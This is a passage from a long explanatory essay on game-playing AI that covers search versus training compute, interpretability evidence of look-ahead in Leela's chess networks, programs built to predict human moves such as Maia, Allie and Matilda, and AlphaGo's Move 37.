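since 10^1.18 is about 15. The rule holds until the search is down to a single position, and then there is nothing left to replace. By this rate, cutting the search computation by a factor of 500 takes about 200 times as much training.

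Whether it is worth replacing search with extra training depends on how much the program will play. Suppose that training takes a million units of computation and each move then takes 150 units of search. Ten times the training takes an extra nine million units and brings each move down to 10. At 140 units saved per move, the extra training is recovered after about 64,000 moves, or roughly a thousand games. Extra training therefore makes sense for a program that millions of people use, but search takes far less computation overall if the program only has to win a single match.

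Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised by the rate. Jones's explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play in every position that might come up.

Hex on a small board is much simpler than chess or Go, and perfect play is within reach. Still, *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that Elo also grows with the logarithm of training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. I found only scattered evidence for the bigger games. Leela's newest transformer plays at 2,374 Elo from its policy head and at 2,466 when it evaluates every move with its value head. AlphaZero needed 400 visits to reach 2,470. Better training and a better design have added about as much strength as AlphaZero's short search did.

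*CHSM8* reports a similar case with ChessLFM, a network with 231 million weights that gains about 310 points from a search three moves deep but takes 30 times as long per move. Two of the *CHSM8* models, using a single pass per move, are still 50 to 70 points stronger than ChessLFM with search. Pairs like this are useful for studying how search affects a program's style, because only one player searches and the two are close in strength.

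About thirty times as much training was not enough to replace a long search in KataGo. The newer network had some 15,000 GPU-days of training, against 513 for the 2019 one. At Jones's rate, that should make up for about a 50-fold difference in search. The newer network played without search against the 2019 one with 1,600 visits and lost badly, as expected from that rate.

Another way to put more computation into training is to use a larger network. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) estimates that AlphaZero might have been stronger for the same training computation with a network up to a hundred times larger, if the pattern in Connect Four and Pentago carries over. But each pass would take more computation, so the network would be much slower to run, which is a problem in timed games. Playing without search can also take a lot of computation. The 270-million-weight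 transformer uses about 427 billion arithmetic operations to choose a move. Leela's newest policy head uses 7.6 billion, so with the same computation Leela could run a search of more than 50 visits.

Training the same network for longer eventually brings little improvement. Braun continued training and found that its strength plateaued at both 64 and 400 visits, and he expects further training to add tens of points rather than hundreds. Search didn't fully make up for a smaller network, either. Braun trained a network about one thirteenth the size to imitate the full one, and with 100,000 visits it reached 2,873 points, slightly below the full network with 1,000 visits.

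Miłosz and colleagues tried to make Leela's BT4 network stronger at playing without search. Its policy head had learned to copy how a search divides its visits, which isn't quite the same as learning which move is most likely to win. They had the network play itself without search and adjusted it toward moves that led to better results. After 2,000 training steps, the best version was about 17 points stronger, with a margin of error of 8, though some of that gain is probably luck because they tested many variants. For comparison, they trained another copy only on chess puzzles. It solved 96.8% of the test puzzles, up from 93.9%, but lost 730 of 1,000 games against the original. Leela Chess Zero's comparison with DeepMind's transformer uses only puzzles, so it is weaker evidence about playing strength than it seems.

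Search remains useful as networks improve, because a better network also makes the search better. On the graph by Wang and colleagues, the curves for weaker and stronger KataGo networks have about the same shape, and the stronger networks' curves are higher. In chess, the advantage of a better network seems to shrink with search. Leela's 191-million-weight transformer beats the convolutional network by 278 points when both use only the policy head, and by a little over 100 when both search. Draws explain part of the smaller gap, but search also corrects some of the mistakes in the weaker network's first guess.

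## Whether the network looks ahead inside a single pass

In a single pass, Leela's transformers process a position through 15 layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before. Training pushes the policy head to match the results of searches, so the layers may have learned to work out a few moves in advance, or they may have learned many patterns that usually indicate the right move.

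Jenner and colleagues looked for signs of look-ahead in Leela's T82 network, using only its policy head. The network stores a list of numbers, called activations, for each of the 64 squares, and every layer updates all 64 lists. Attention heads, which are parts of each layer, copy information from one square's list to another's. Information about a move tends to be stored in the lists for the squares it involves, which makes the network easier to study than most.

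### Puzzles that call for calculation

Players can choose many moves without calculating, so Jenner and colleagues wanted positions where simple patterns were unlikely to be enough. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a record of the best play by both sides that follows. They then filtered the puzzles using a Leela network with 390,000 weights, compared with T82's 109 million.

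- They discarded a puzzle if the tiny network gave any of the solver's moves a probability above 10%. This removed the easy ones.
- They kept only puzzles in which T82 gave each of the solver's moves at least 50%. If T82 misses the solution, there is no reason to expect the winning line in its activations.
- They required the tiny network to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that the line was close to forced.

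About 22,500 puzzles passed the selection by Jenner and colleagues, who used a copy of T82 retrained to ignore the preceding positions. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* repeats the selection with the original T82, which uses those positions as input, and gets 23,601.

In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6 with check, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both sides' moves. In 83% of the puzzles, as in this one, the opponent's reply lands on the square the solver has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece. Before the filtering, the figure was 47%.

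### Three tests for a move that has not happened yet

Activation patching replaces a small part of a network's activations on one position with the corresponding activations from another. Jenner and colleagues altered each puzzle slightly by adding or removing a pawn or moving another piece. They picked a change that cut T82's probability for the winning move to below 10% but barely affected the tiny network. After running T82 on both versions, they reran the original puzzle and replaced one square's activations at one layer with those from the altered version. If the winning move's probability fell sharply, the replaced activations had held information the network needed.

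They measured the damage in log odds, which is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) for a move with probability *p*. In the early layers, the altered square matters most, since nothing else differs between the two inputs. In the late layers, the square where the first move lands matters most, because the policy head computes the move's score partly from that square. In between, the square where the *third* move lands (h4 in the example) becomes important. Patching it at layer 10 lowers the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to take a move from 50% to 13%. The largest effect among the other 61 squares in each puzzle averaged 0.55, enough to take a move from 50% to 37%.

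The researchers then asked how information gets from the third move's square to the first move's. An attention head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, each of which sets how much information one square takes from another. In 30% of the puzzles, the largest entry of one head in layer 12 was the one that carries information from the third move's landing square to the first move's. The researchers set only that entry to zero and left the network's other 1.5 million or so attention entries alone. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, the log odds of the winning move fell by more than 1.5, enough to lower its probability from 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 entries to zero together did much less damage. The entry mattered less in the remaining puzzles, so the network must have other ways of solving them.

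T82 also has heads whose attention follows the moves of a particular piece, including 29 for rooks. When the third move is a rook move, blocking the information the rook heads take from its landing square should hide what the rook would do there. Jenner and colleagues did this for whichever piece made the third move, and the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces, or blocking a random square, had little effect.

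The remaining test used a probe, a small separate model trained to read a particular fact from the network's activations. Given the square where the first move lands, the probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy on puzzles it had not trained on. A probe trained on a copy of the network with random weights reached only 15%, so the probe wasn't working out the answer by itself.

The probe shows only that the information is somewhere in the activations. The other two tests show that the network uses it, since removing it changes the output. Together, the three tests are strong evidence that T82 represents a later move of the winning line and that its choice of first move depends on it, at least in sacrifices with a forced reply. When the reply lands on a different square, the effects are generally much weaker, and cutting the single entry in layer 12 does less damage than cutting the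 other 4,095.

### Longer lines and second candidates

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. A probe could still find the seventh move's landing square more often than chance, but its accuracy was low. Cruz puts the limit of the network's look-ahead at around that move.

Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square, and the results depend heavily on this pattern. The network relies most on a later move when the opponent captures on the square the solver just moved to and the solver then moves somewhere else. It relies on the later move least when the solver recaptures on the square of the opponent's last move. The head in layer 12 responds to the first pattern whether it occurs at moves one to three or three to five. This head also matters more when the line ends in checkmate,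 while a different head in the same layer matters more when it doesn't.

Jenner and colleagues followed only one line in each puzzle, which left open whether the network compares lines. Cruz tested this on 609 puzzles with two good first moves, where the network gave each move a probability of about one half. Patching the square of one line's third move often raised the probability of the other line's first move, as expected if the network evaluates both lines and compares them.

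But the policy head's probabilities must add up to one, so anything that lowers the score of one move raises the probability of the other. The result shows that each first move's score depends on its own continuation, but the network may compare the moves only when it converts scores to probabilities. Even if the network does compare the two lines, the researcher selected them because the network was split between them.

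### Tracing the whole computation in BT4

Lin and colleagues tried to trace everything that leads to a move in Leela's BT4 network. They trained substitutes for the parts of each layer that approximate the same computation with thousands of simpler elements called features. Only 30 features are active on a square at a time. Many have a plain meaning, such as "an enemy rook defends this square". The researchers switched features off one by one and recorded how each move's probability changed.

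The 100 most influential features behind each of the network's top two moves overlapped by 7% on average, compared with 0.2% for random sets. The overlap was under 2% when the network strongly preferred one move and 14% when both moves started from the same square. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, switching off a feature changed later features behind the same move by 67% on average and those behind the other move by 2%.

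BT4 therefore seems to score candidate moves side by side, with little information passing between them. This is partly due to its design, because the policy head computes a move's score from only two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Side-by-side scoring would also look the same whether each score came from looking ahead or from recognizing patterns.

One of the traced positions has the same knight sacrifice on g6 and rook mate on h4 as the earlier example. Features for a rook attack are active on h4 and feed into the knight's landing square. This agrees with the earlier finding, which came from a different network and a different method, but it is a single case. The substitutes are also imperfect. Lin and colleagues report only that each captures more than 60% of the variation in the output it replaces.

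### A network trained to write out the future

Any look-ahead in T82 and BT4 is a by-product of their training. Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion*, trained a chess network to look ahead on purpose. Their model, DiffuSearch, generates a continuation of four moves from the current position, along with the positions between them. It was trained on examples from Stockfish's best lines.

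DiffuSearch uses diffusion, a method best known from image generators. It starts with a blank continuation and fills in the whole thing. It then blanks out the guesses with the lowest probability and fills those in again, for 20 rounds by default. The program plays the first move of the finished continuation. This takes about 20 passes through the network instead of one, but no search tree is built.

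Ye and colleagues compared it with networks of the same type, trained on positions from the same 100,000 games.

| Player | Elo | Puzzles solved | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, one pass | 1,467 | 20.8% | 36.6% |
| Policy with 100 visits of tree search | 1,469 | 20.7% | 38.1% |
| DiffuSearch | 1,995 | 58.5% | 48.7% |

DiffuSearch is far stronger than the one-pass policy. It also beat tree search, but that result is less impressive because the search added only 2 points, whereas AlphaZero and T82 each gained more than 500 from 400 visits. The value network that guided the search was probably too weak to help, since it was rated only 1,078 when it chose moves by itself. How DiffuSearch would do against a good search is unknown.

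It is also doubtful that the gain comes from planning. In a smaller experiment, a network trained without continuations matched Stockfish's move 22.1% of the time, compared with 41.3% for DiffuSearch. Ye and colleagues then replaced the later moves in the training lines with random ones but kept the positions that resulted from those moves. Accuracy fell only to 39.5%. When they also made the positions random, the gain almost vanished. A random continuation gives no information about which first move is best, so most of the improvement seems to come from learning how moves change the board.

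Training a network to write out the continuation in one go didn't work either. It reached 20.6%, slightly worse than with no continuation. In the smaller experiment, only about half of the fourth moves in DiffuSearch's continuations were legal, even with 20 rounds. A tree search never produces illegal moves, because the program applies the rules at every step.

### Calculation or many overlapping patterns

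The measurements on T82 leave room for doubt that it calculates. Suppose training produced a rule like "a knight check beside the king is good if a pawn has to capture the knight and a rook can reach the file this opens". Because the rule involves the square where the rook will land, activations on that square would matter, some attention head would have to carry them to the knight's square, and a probe could read off the rook move. All three tests could therefore give the results they did without the network playing through the moves.

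*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* cites precedents for both heuristics and planning inside neural networks. Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of heuristics instead of a general method, while other studies found planning inside networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes.

Several findings count against look-ahead. The network's mechanisms differ between types of sacrifice and between mating and non-mating lines, which looks more like a set of specialized tricks than one procedure. Looking ahead means considering the opponent's reply, but Cruz found no type of puzzle in which patching the reply's square had a significant effect. This null result is weak evidence, because the replies in these puzzles are mostly obvious and probes recover some information about them.

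The case hardest to reconcile with calculation is a position from Lin and colleagues in which White has mate in one. BT4 gives the mate a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Removing White's pawn on g2, which is irrelevant to the mate, raises the mate's probability to 91.7%. A one-move look-ahead would find the mate with or without that pawn. Such failures are rare, as BT4 solves 99.6% of mate-in-one puzzles, compared with 89.0% of mate-in-three puzzles and 70.7% of mate-in-five puzzles.

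In favour of look-ahead, the head in layer 12 does the same job at different points in a line, and a network that had memorized each combination separately would not need such a reusable part. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* applies T82's policy head to the activations after each layer, to find the move the network would play if the later layers did nothing. The resulting players improve slowly to a rating of 1,117 after layer 11, and the last three layers take them to 2,268. In one puzzle, the early layers favour captures, the middle ones favour checks, and the winning knight sacrifice ranks first only at the end. The timing also fits look-ahead, because the large gain starts at about the layer where information from the third move reaches the first move's square. However, the last three layers do other things as well, and they sometimes discard a solution that look-ahead had found.

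The best way to separate the two readings would be to overwrite the activations that represent the opponent's expected reply with those for another legal reply, then check whether the third move changes to the right answer. It should change if the network plays through the line, but not if it has matched a stored pattern. Researchers could also add irrelevant pawns to thousands of puzzles to find out whether the g2 case is an isolated one. Cruz suggests testing the network on positions absent from the training data and on chess with slightly different rules. Positions where the opponent has several good replies, each needing a different answer, would be especially useful because the original filter removed most of them.

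### How far the label "heuristic" fits

For most positions, "heuristic" is still the best available description of the raw policy. It uses the same amount of computation on a trivial recapture as on a mating attack, and it can't check a conclusion by setting up the resulting position and evaluating it. The evidence for look-ahead comes from about 2.5% of a collection of already unusual puzzles, and nobody has measured how much look-ahead contributes in ordinary play.

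In forcing positions, the network's score for a move depends on where pieces will land two or more moves later, whether it gets this from calculation or from very elaborate patterns. "Without search" is accurate if it means that the program builds no tree, but misleading if it suggests that the network judges only the current position.

The two modes differ more clearly in how many outcomes they compare. So far, researchers have shown the raw policy comparing at most two short lines at once, using scores that the network computes in a single pass. Tree search with 800 visits evaluates hundreds of positions and can drop the move it first ranked highest when one of them turns out badly.

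## Which mode plays more like a human

When AlphaZero's chess games appeared, many commentators thought it played in a more human style than earlier engines, although it had not trained on any human games. A program could play like a person because it learned from people's games instead of its own, or because it picks moves without comparing thousands of continuations. To find out which matters more, researchers have to vary the training data and the search separately.

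Most studies measure humanlike play by move-matching, which is how often, in positions from games between people, the program picks the move that the person played.

### Maia, a network for each level of player

In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained networks to predict human moves in chess games from Lichess. They sorted the games by the players' ratings into nine bands, from 1100–1199 to 1900–1999, and trained a separate network, Maia, on 12 million games from each. Maia has the same two heads as Leela, but its policy head learns to predict the move a person played. The researchers tested the networks on 10,000 other games per band, leaving out each player's first five moves, which people often know by heart, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock.

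Stockfish, tested at 15 search depths, matched between 33% and 41% of the human moves. Across eight snapshots of Leela from different stages of its training, the best result rose from 26% for an early snapshot to 46% for the strongest one. The Maia networks peaked at between 50.8% and 52.9%. Maia's worst result, from the 1900 network predicting players rated 1100, was 46%, as high as the best result from any version of Leela or Stockfish.

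Each Maia network predicted moves best for players close to its own rating band, and its accuracy fell for players further above or below it. Every version of Stockfish matched strong players better than weak ones, and the deepest search matched players of almost every level best. The best version of Stockfish for predicting a beginner's moves is therefore the strongest one, even though it plays far better than any beginner. Limiting an engine's search makes it lose more games, but it doesn't make the same mistakes as people.

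Stockfish does not steadily play less like a human as it searches deeper. It matched at most 39.1% of human moves at depth 1, only 35.4% at depth 5, and 41.1% at depth 15. People often play good moves, so an engine that finds more of them can match people more often.

Training on human games made a much bigger difference. The best Maia network predicted the moves of players rated 1900 about seven percentage points more accurately than the best Leela snapshot. Leela still played somewhat like a human. Its strongest snapshot chose the same move as the 1900 Maia network in 63% of positions, but matched Stockfish at depth 15 in only 47%.

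McIlroy-Young and colleagues then gave Maia a tree search of 10 visits per move. Its match rate fell by 5 to 10 percentage points, and more visits made no further difference. They concluded that search makes predictions of human moves less accurate, and Maia plays without it.

### Search that stays close to the human policy

Jacob and colleagues repeated the experiment with several values of the constant *c*, which sets how closely the search follows the prior. They used three of the Maia networks, each with 50 visits per move. For Go, they trained their own network on about 73,000 professional games played up to 2014 and tested it on games from 2015 and 2016. The table gives the percentage of human moves matched.

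| Network | No search | *c* = 10 | *c* = 5 | *c* = 2 | *c* = 1 | *c* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maia 1100 | 51.1 | 51.2 | 51.3 | 50.8 | 49.5 | 47.4 |
| Maia 1500 | 52.4 | 52.7 | 52.9 | 52.8 | 51.9 | 50.1 |
| Maia 1900 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 53.8 | 52.4 |
| Go, professionals | 57.8 | 58.1 | 58.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 | 57.1 |

Search improved every network at some setting. The gains are only 0.2 to 1.1 points, but the standard error is about 0.1, so most of them are not noise. As the players get stronger, the gains grow and the best value of *c* falls from 5 to 2. Both trends make sense if stronger players look further ahead and care about smaller differences between moves. Search helped even more when a Maia network predicted the moves of players rated above its own band.

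When *c* is 0.5, all four networks match human moves less often with search than without it. Lowering *c* or adding visits weakens the influence of the human prior. In a position with 30 legal moves, a search with *c* = 0.5 and 50 visits can depart from the prior about as much as one with *c* = 2 and 2,000 visits. A search of a million visits can depart from it even further and choose a move that people would hardly ever consider, as AlphaGo did with Move 37.

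The decline at low *c* may have a second cause. With only 50 visits, a low *c* makes the search rely on poor estimates, so some of the unhuman moves may be errors rather than clever discoveries. Running the same test with thousands of visits would show how much each cause contributes.

Jacob and colleagues explain that earlier work used the search parameters of a standard engine, which are chosen for strength. That probably explains part of the difference, but with their loosest setting Jacob and colleagues lost at most 3.7 points, less than McIlroy-Young and colleagues lost with a search one fifth as long. It is unclear which parameter caused the extra loss.

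Search also made the programs much stronger. Jacob and colleagues played 1,000 games at each setting between a network with search and the same network without it. Both sides picked moves at random, weighted by the probabilities they had assigned them. At some settings the searching side won more than 90% of the games and still matched human moves more often. Over most of the range they tested, search made the program stronger and more likely to match human moves.

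### The same idea in a game with simultaneous moves

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for territory and all move at once, so ordinary tree search doesn't work. Jacob and colleagues wrote an algorithm for it called piKL-hedge, which states the penalty for leaving human play openly. Each player tries to maximize

*u*(π) − λ · KL(π, τ)

Here π is the player's own policy, *u*(π) is its expected payoff against the other players, and τ is the anchor, a policy that a network learned from human games. The divergence runs in the opposite direction from the one in tree search, but the researchers found that this made little difference.

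The algorithm simulates the current turn many times, with every player adjusting to the others, and keeps track of how well each action would have done. After many rounds, each player's probabilities approach

π(*a*) ∝ τ(*a*) · exp(*ū*(*a*) / λ)

where *ū*(*a*) is the average payoff of action *a* over the simulated rounds. An action starts with its human probability, and a higher payoff multiplies that probability. Take the earlier example of three moves with priors of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05 and values of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60. With λ = 0.1, the probabilities become 0.61, 0.27 and 0.12, still close to the human ones. With λ = 0.01, the third move gets more than 99%.

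With a penalty of λ = 0.1, the program predicted human moves about as well as the imitation network and scored 1.4 times as much as that network in games against six copies of it. With λ = 0.001, it predicted human moves less well but still beat search without a penalty by about 5% in score and 6% in accuracy. Two programs trained mainly by reinforcement learning matched only 29.1% and 37.8% of human moves.

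Mildly biasing the Diplomacy program toward human play made it stronger as well as more human. Jacob and colleagues suggest this is because no single strategy in Diplomacy works best against everyone, so a good player has to predict what the others will actually do. In chess and Go, by contrast, a perfect player would never need to know what people usually play, and a program can become superhuman without learning it.

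### Matching the strength of human opponents

Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested search against live opponents in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*. They trained one network, Allie, on 91 million blitz games from Lichess. Its input includes both players' ratings, so it can imitate a beginner or a master. Besides the move and the likely winner, Allie predicts how many seconds a person would spend on the move. One version averages 50 search visits per move and searches more when the predicted thinking time is longer. Allie's policy and value estimates both come from human games, so the search compares continuations without using an engine's evaluations.

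On 884,049 test positions, Allie matched 55.7% of human moves without search and 55.9% with it. The Maia network for the nearest rating band matched 51.6%. Search made almost no difference overall, but it raised the match rate for players rated 2300 and above.

The difference was much larger in the games. Four versions of Allie and the Maia networks played a total of 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people on Lichess, and the researchers calculated each one's performance rating. The table shows the three versions of Allie that adjusted to each opponent's rating.

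| Version | Against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,134 | 2,136 | 127 |
| 50 visits on every move | 1,180 | 2,318 | 80 |
| More visits where people think longer | 1,196 | 2,528 | 49 |

Against weak players, all three versions were close to the right level. Against the strongest, the version without search played about 360 points too weakly. When the network was set to imitate a player rated 2500, playing the most probable move instead of a random draw raised its performance only to 2260. According to Zhang and colleagues, the network without search blundered pieces in ways that strong players do not.

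The version that searched according to human thinking time performed 210 points better against the strongest players than the version with 50 visits on every move. Both used the same computation on average, so the gain came from searching more on the moves where people think longer. But these were blitz games, which last only a few minutes, and the result may not carry over to slower chess.

### Predicting players rated 3000 and above

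Monroe and colleagues also used their Chessformer design for Maia-3, a single network that takes both players' ratings and the last eight positions as input. On Allie's test games, a version with 23 million weights matched 56.6% of the players' moves and a larger one 57.1%, both without search. Carlson (2026) quotes these figures in *Matilda*, a preprint that uses Maia-3 as its starting point.

Maia-3 has little training data on the very best players. All players rated above 2600 together account for about as many games as a single 100-point band lower down. In one middlegame position, Carlson found that raising the players' ratings to 3200 cut the probability of the network's top move from 65% to 27%, a change its training could not justify.

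Carlson's program, Matilda, keeps Maia-3 unchanged and adds search in four steps:

1. Maia-3 proposes the 16 moves it considers most likely. Even among players rated 3000 and above, the move actually played is on this list 99.7% of the time.
2. Stockfish searches the position and scores each of the 16 moves.
3. A small network with 1.7 million weights reads both sets of numbers and raises or lowers each move's probability.
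4. The program rescales the probabilities over all the legal moves.

Before training, the small network makes no changes, so Matilda starts out identical to Maia-3. Any improvement comes from learning, from human games, when to rely on the engine. Matilda uses the engine's search as evidence for its predictions, but the engine never picks the move.

On blitz games by players rated 3000 and above, Matilda raised the match rate from 60.1% to 66.1%. With slower games included, the rate rose from 61.1% to 68.2%. The test covers only 105 players, but Matilda predicted the moves of 91% of them better than Maia-3 did.

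Carlson first removed bots and accounts that Lichess had marked for breaking its rules, which made up 76% to 98% of the original sample above a rating of 3000. Without this step, the task would largely have been using one engine to predict another. Cheats whom Lichess hadn't caught would still inflate the result, but cheating seems unlikely to explain a gain spread over nearly all the players.

To check that the search was responsible, Carlson trained two copies of the small network on the same data, one with Stockfish's scores and one without. Their error was measured as the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the program gave to the move the person played. This measure is more sensitive than the match rate. The copy without the scores was only 0.5% better than Maia-3. Adding the scores reduced the error by a further 9.6% for players rated 3000 and above. Leela's scores gave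 similar gains, except in the top group, where the gain was smaller.

The scores improved predictions most in positions where Maia-3's top prediction was at least a pawn worse than the best move and the player found Stockfish's first choice instead. In those positions, the scores cut the prediction error by 41%. When the player didn't choose Stockfish's first choice, the scores made the prediction about 4% worse.

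Matilda gains almost nothing on blitz games below a rating of 2800, but this doesn't show that search begins to matter at that rating, because Carlson didn't give the network engine scores for those games. Between 2700 and 2800, the error fell by 6.8% in slower games, which did have scores, compared with 0.4% in blitz. This difference is hard to interpret, because Maia-3 learned only from blitz, and some of the gain may come from learning how people play when they have more time.

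### Do the results mean that strong players calculate?

Carlson interprets the results as evidence of calculation. In the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's studies, masters calculated little more than weaker players, and later work attributed their advantage to recognizing patterns. Carlson argues that Maia-3 supplies the pattern recognition and that Stockfish represents the later stage, when a master checks a few candidate moves in depth.

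The data fit this account, but they would also fit a player with very good intuition who calculates nothing. The engine scores give the small network only information about which moves are good. Strong players choose good moves more often, so the scores would help to predict their moves however they found them. Allie's results are better evidence, because its search relies only on its human-trained network and still improves the prediction of strong players. People certainly do calculate at the board, and the experiments show that a single pass through a network of this size misses part of what strong players find.

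Another possibility is that strong players remember moves they have seen engines play. Carlson tested this in Go, using a KataGo network trained to imitate people and a KataGo search. Adding the search reduced the error by 1.8% for professional games from 2014 and 2015, before AlphaGo, and by 2.2% for games from 2025. The gains are statistically indistinguishable, so professionals were already playing moves that search rates highly before they had strong programs to learn from.

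For Go amateurs, the gain was about zero. But the search on their positions was much thinner and scored only about a third of the candidate moves, so the difference between amateurs and professionals may come partly from the method. Each figure for Matilda also comes from a single training run.

### Training data and search side by side

The table groups the match rates by what the program learned from and whether it searched. Rates are directly comparable only when they are for the same players, because strong players' moves are easier to predict.

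| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from human games | Maia 1900: 53.2%; Allie: 55.7%; Maia-3 on players above 3000: 60.1% | Maia 1900: 54.3% with *c* = 2, 52.4% with *c* = 0.5; Allie: 55.9%; Matilda on players above 3000: 66.1% |
| Did not learn from human games | – | Stockfish: 33–41% |

Leela belongs in the bottom row, but McIlroy-Young and colleagues varied how long it had trained, not how much it searched, so their figures of 26% to 46% can't be split between the two columns.

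Training data matter most, since every program that learned from human games matches human moves better than every program that didn't, with or without search. A light search that stays close to the human policy hardly changes the match rate for club players. For the strongest players, it makes the program clearly more human, and Matilda gains six points from it, almost as much as Maia's lead over Leela. Search makes play less human when the human prior no longer constrains it, either because *c* is low or because the program makes many visits.

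This only partly answers the question for KataGo and Leela, which learn by self-play. Their policy is trained to predict the results of their own past searches, so a short search that stays close to the policy resembles human play only where people and the program happen to agree. The raw policy is probably still more human than a long search for a weak or average player, since a long search finds moves that such players would miss. But the raw policy also makes occasional blunders that no strong player would make. Testing a self-play network on the same human games at 1, 100 and 10,000 visits would settle this and take little compute.

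### What a match rate misses

Move-matching scores only the program's single most likely move. Suppose 55% of people would play one move in a position and 45% another. A program that always predicts the first move scores 55%, and so does one that gives both moves exactly the right probabilities. No program can score higher here unless it can tell the players apart.

A program that played like these people would draw its move at random, choosing the first move 55% of the time and the second 45%. It would match a randomly chosen person only about 50% of the time, since 0.55² + 0.45² is 0.505. A program that always chose the first move would match 55% of the time, even though it imitates people less faithfully.

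Always choosing the most popular move also changes how strong the program is. Different people make different mistakes, so the most popular move is often better than the one a given player would make. Jacob and colleagues note that the weakest Maia networks seem to outplay the people they imitate for this reason. The strongest network, however, falls hundreds of rating points short of players rated 1900 to 1999, except in very fast games, where people have little time to calculate.

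Measures that use all the probabilities avoid part of the problem. On blitz games by players above 3000, Matilda lowered the average −log *p* by 18.5%. Jacob and colleagues found that search also improved this measure in chess and Go, once they replaced visit counts with the exact probabilities from Grill's formula.

A match rate also counts every position equally, so an obvious recapture, which people usually agree on, adds as much as the one difficult decision in a game. Allie's match rates with and without search differ by 0.2 percentage points, but against players rated 2500 the two versions performed almost 400 rating points apart.

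Allie's opponents could also comment on its play. One liked that it "makes human mistakes", and another felt they were playing a person, even though they faced the version without search. Several complained that it blundered late in the game. They all knew they were playing a bot, so Zhang and colleagues suggest a proper Turing test, in which people play without knowing whether their opponent is human.

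## Unexpected moves found by search

A program that searches for long enough can play a move to which its own policy head gave almost no probability. The best-known example is a move AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. DeepMind put the chance of a human playing it at one in 10,000. To play such a move, the program has to try it at least once during the search and evaluate the positions after it as better than those after the move the policy head rated most likely.

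### How a move with a tiny prior gets played

Whether the search tries the move depends on how the program scores moves it has not visited yet. For example, a move in an even Go position might have a prior of 0.0001, with *c* = 2. If the program scores unvisited moves as certain losses, as AlphaZero does, the bonus has to make up the whole difference between a loss and an even game, which takes about six million visits. If it scores them as even, the first visit comes after about 10,000. With the same network, a search of a million visits would therefore try the move only under the second rule.

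After the first visit to an unlikely move, its value matters more than its prior. If the policy head puts nearly all the remaining probability on one other move, the unlikely move gets half of 100,000 visits when its winning chance is about 1.3 percentage points higher. With a million visits, 0.4 points is enough.

Whether search finds an unexpected move also depends partly on luck. If the first evaluation of the move happens to come out 5 percentage points below an even game, the program returns to it only after about 290,000 visits, however good the move is.

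### Move 37

AlphaGo won four of its five games against Lee, the winner of 18 world titles, in Seoul in March 2016, Google reported after the match. AlphaGo played Black in the second game. Michael Redmond, a professional who commentated on the match, wrote in the American Go E-Journal that AlphaGo's openings against Fan Hui had been too orthodox to impress him, but that in this game he saw unconventional, fast moves that put Lee under pressure from the start.

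Kierulf (2016), in *AlphaGo Don’t Care*, picks out the moves that led up to the famous Move 37. At move 13, AlphaGo played at the top of the board, where professionals would first have extended along the bottom. At move 15, it played a peep, a stone that threatens to cut two enemy stones apart, which players usually save for much later. AlphaGo added another stone at move 29, and Kierulf thinks that Move 37 made the plan work.

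Move 37 was a shoulder hit, a stone placed diagonally next to an opposing stone, on the side nearer the centre, to press it toward the edge. In an interview quoted in *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), David Silver, who led the AlphaGo research, explains that Go players learn to play this move only on the third or fourth line from the edge. AlphaGo played it on the fifth. The usual objection to playing it this high is that it lets the opponent take a wide strip of territory underneath, in return for central strength that is harder to turn into points.

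Silver recalls that some players thought the person placing AlphaGo's stones had made a mistake. Marc Lanctot, another member of the team, was watching at DeepMind's London office. He told Dharna and colleagues that the colleague commentating there paused in surprise, and that the room spent the next hour or two trying to work out AlphaGo's plan.

Lee resigned when he was a few points behind. *AlphaGo makes it two in a row!* (British Go Association, 2016) quotes him as saying that he never felt he was leading.

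Hassabis (2026), in *From games to biology and beyond*, writes that about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win, and calls this "incredible foresight". The stone may well have decided the game, but AlphaGo need not have foreseen how. Its search did play quick games to the end from new positions, but the fast policy that chose the moves matched expert moves only 24% of the time. More probably, AlphaGo's evaluations favoured central strength in general, and the stone later proved useful in a particular way.

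### What the one-in-10,000 estimate measured

Fan Hui told the Barbican Centre, for a 2019 exhibition, that the figure came from AlphaGo's own calculations and meant the chance of a player choosing the move. It is therefore a prediction of human behaviour, not a measure of how good the move was.

*Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) explains where such a figure would come from. AlphaGo had separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions. The policy network, which chose moves, learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions played on the KGS server, and it correctly predicted 57% of the moves in a held-out test set. The researchers then improved a copy through self-play until it won more than 80% of games against the original.

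The search nevertheless worked better with priors from the weaker, human-trained network. The researchers suggest that people consider varied promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one. However, the value network, which judges positions, did better when it learned from games played by the stronger, self-trained copy.

AlphaGo's prior therefore estimated how likely a human was to play each move, and its value network estimated who would win if two strong programs played on from the position. The one-in-10,000 figure was probably the move's prior, or close to it. This assumes that the version that played Lee worked the same way as the one the paper describes, which beat Fan Hui five months earlier.

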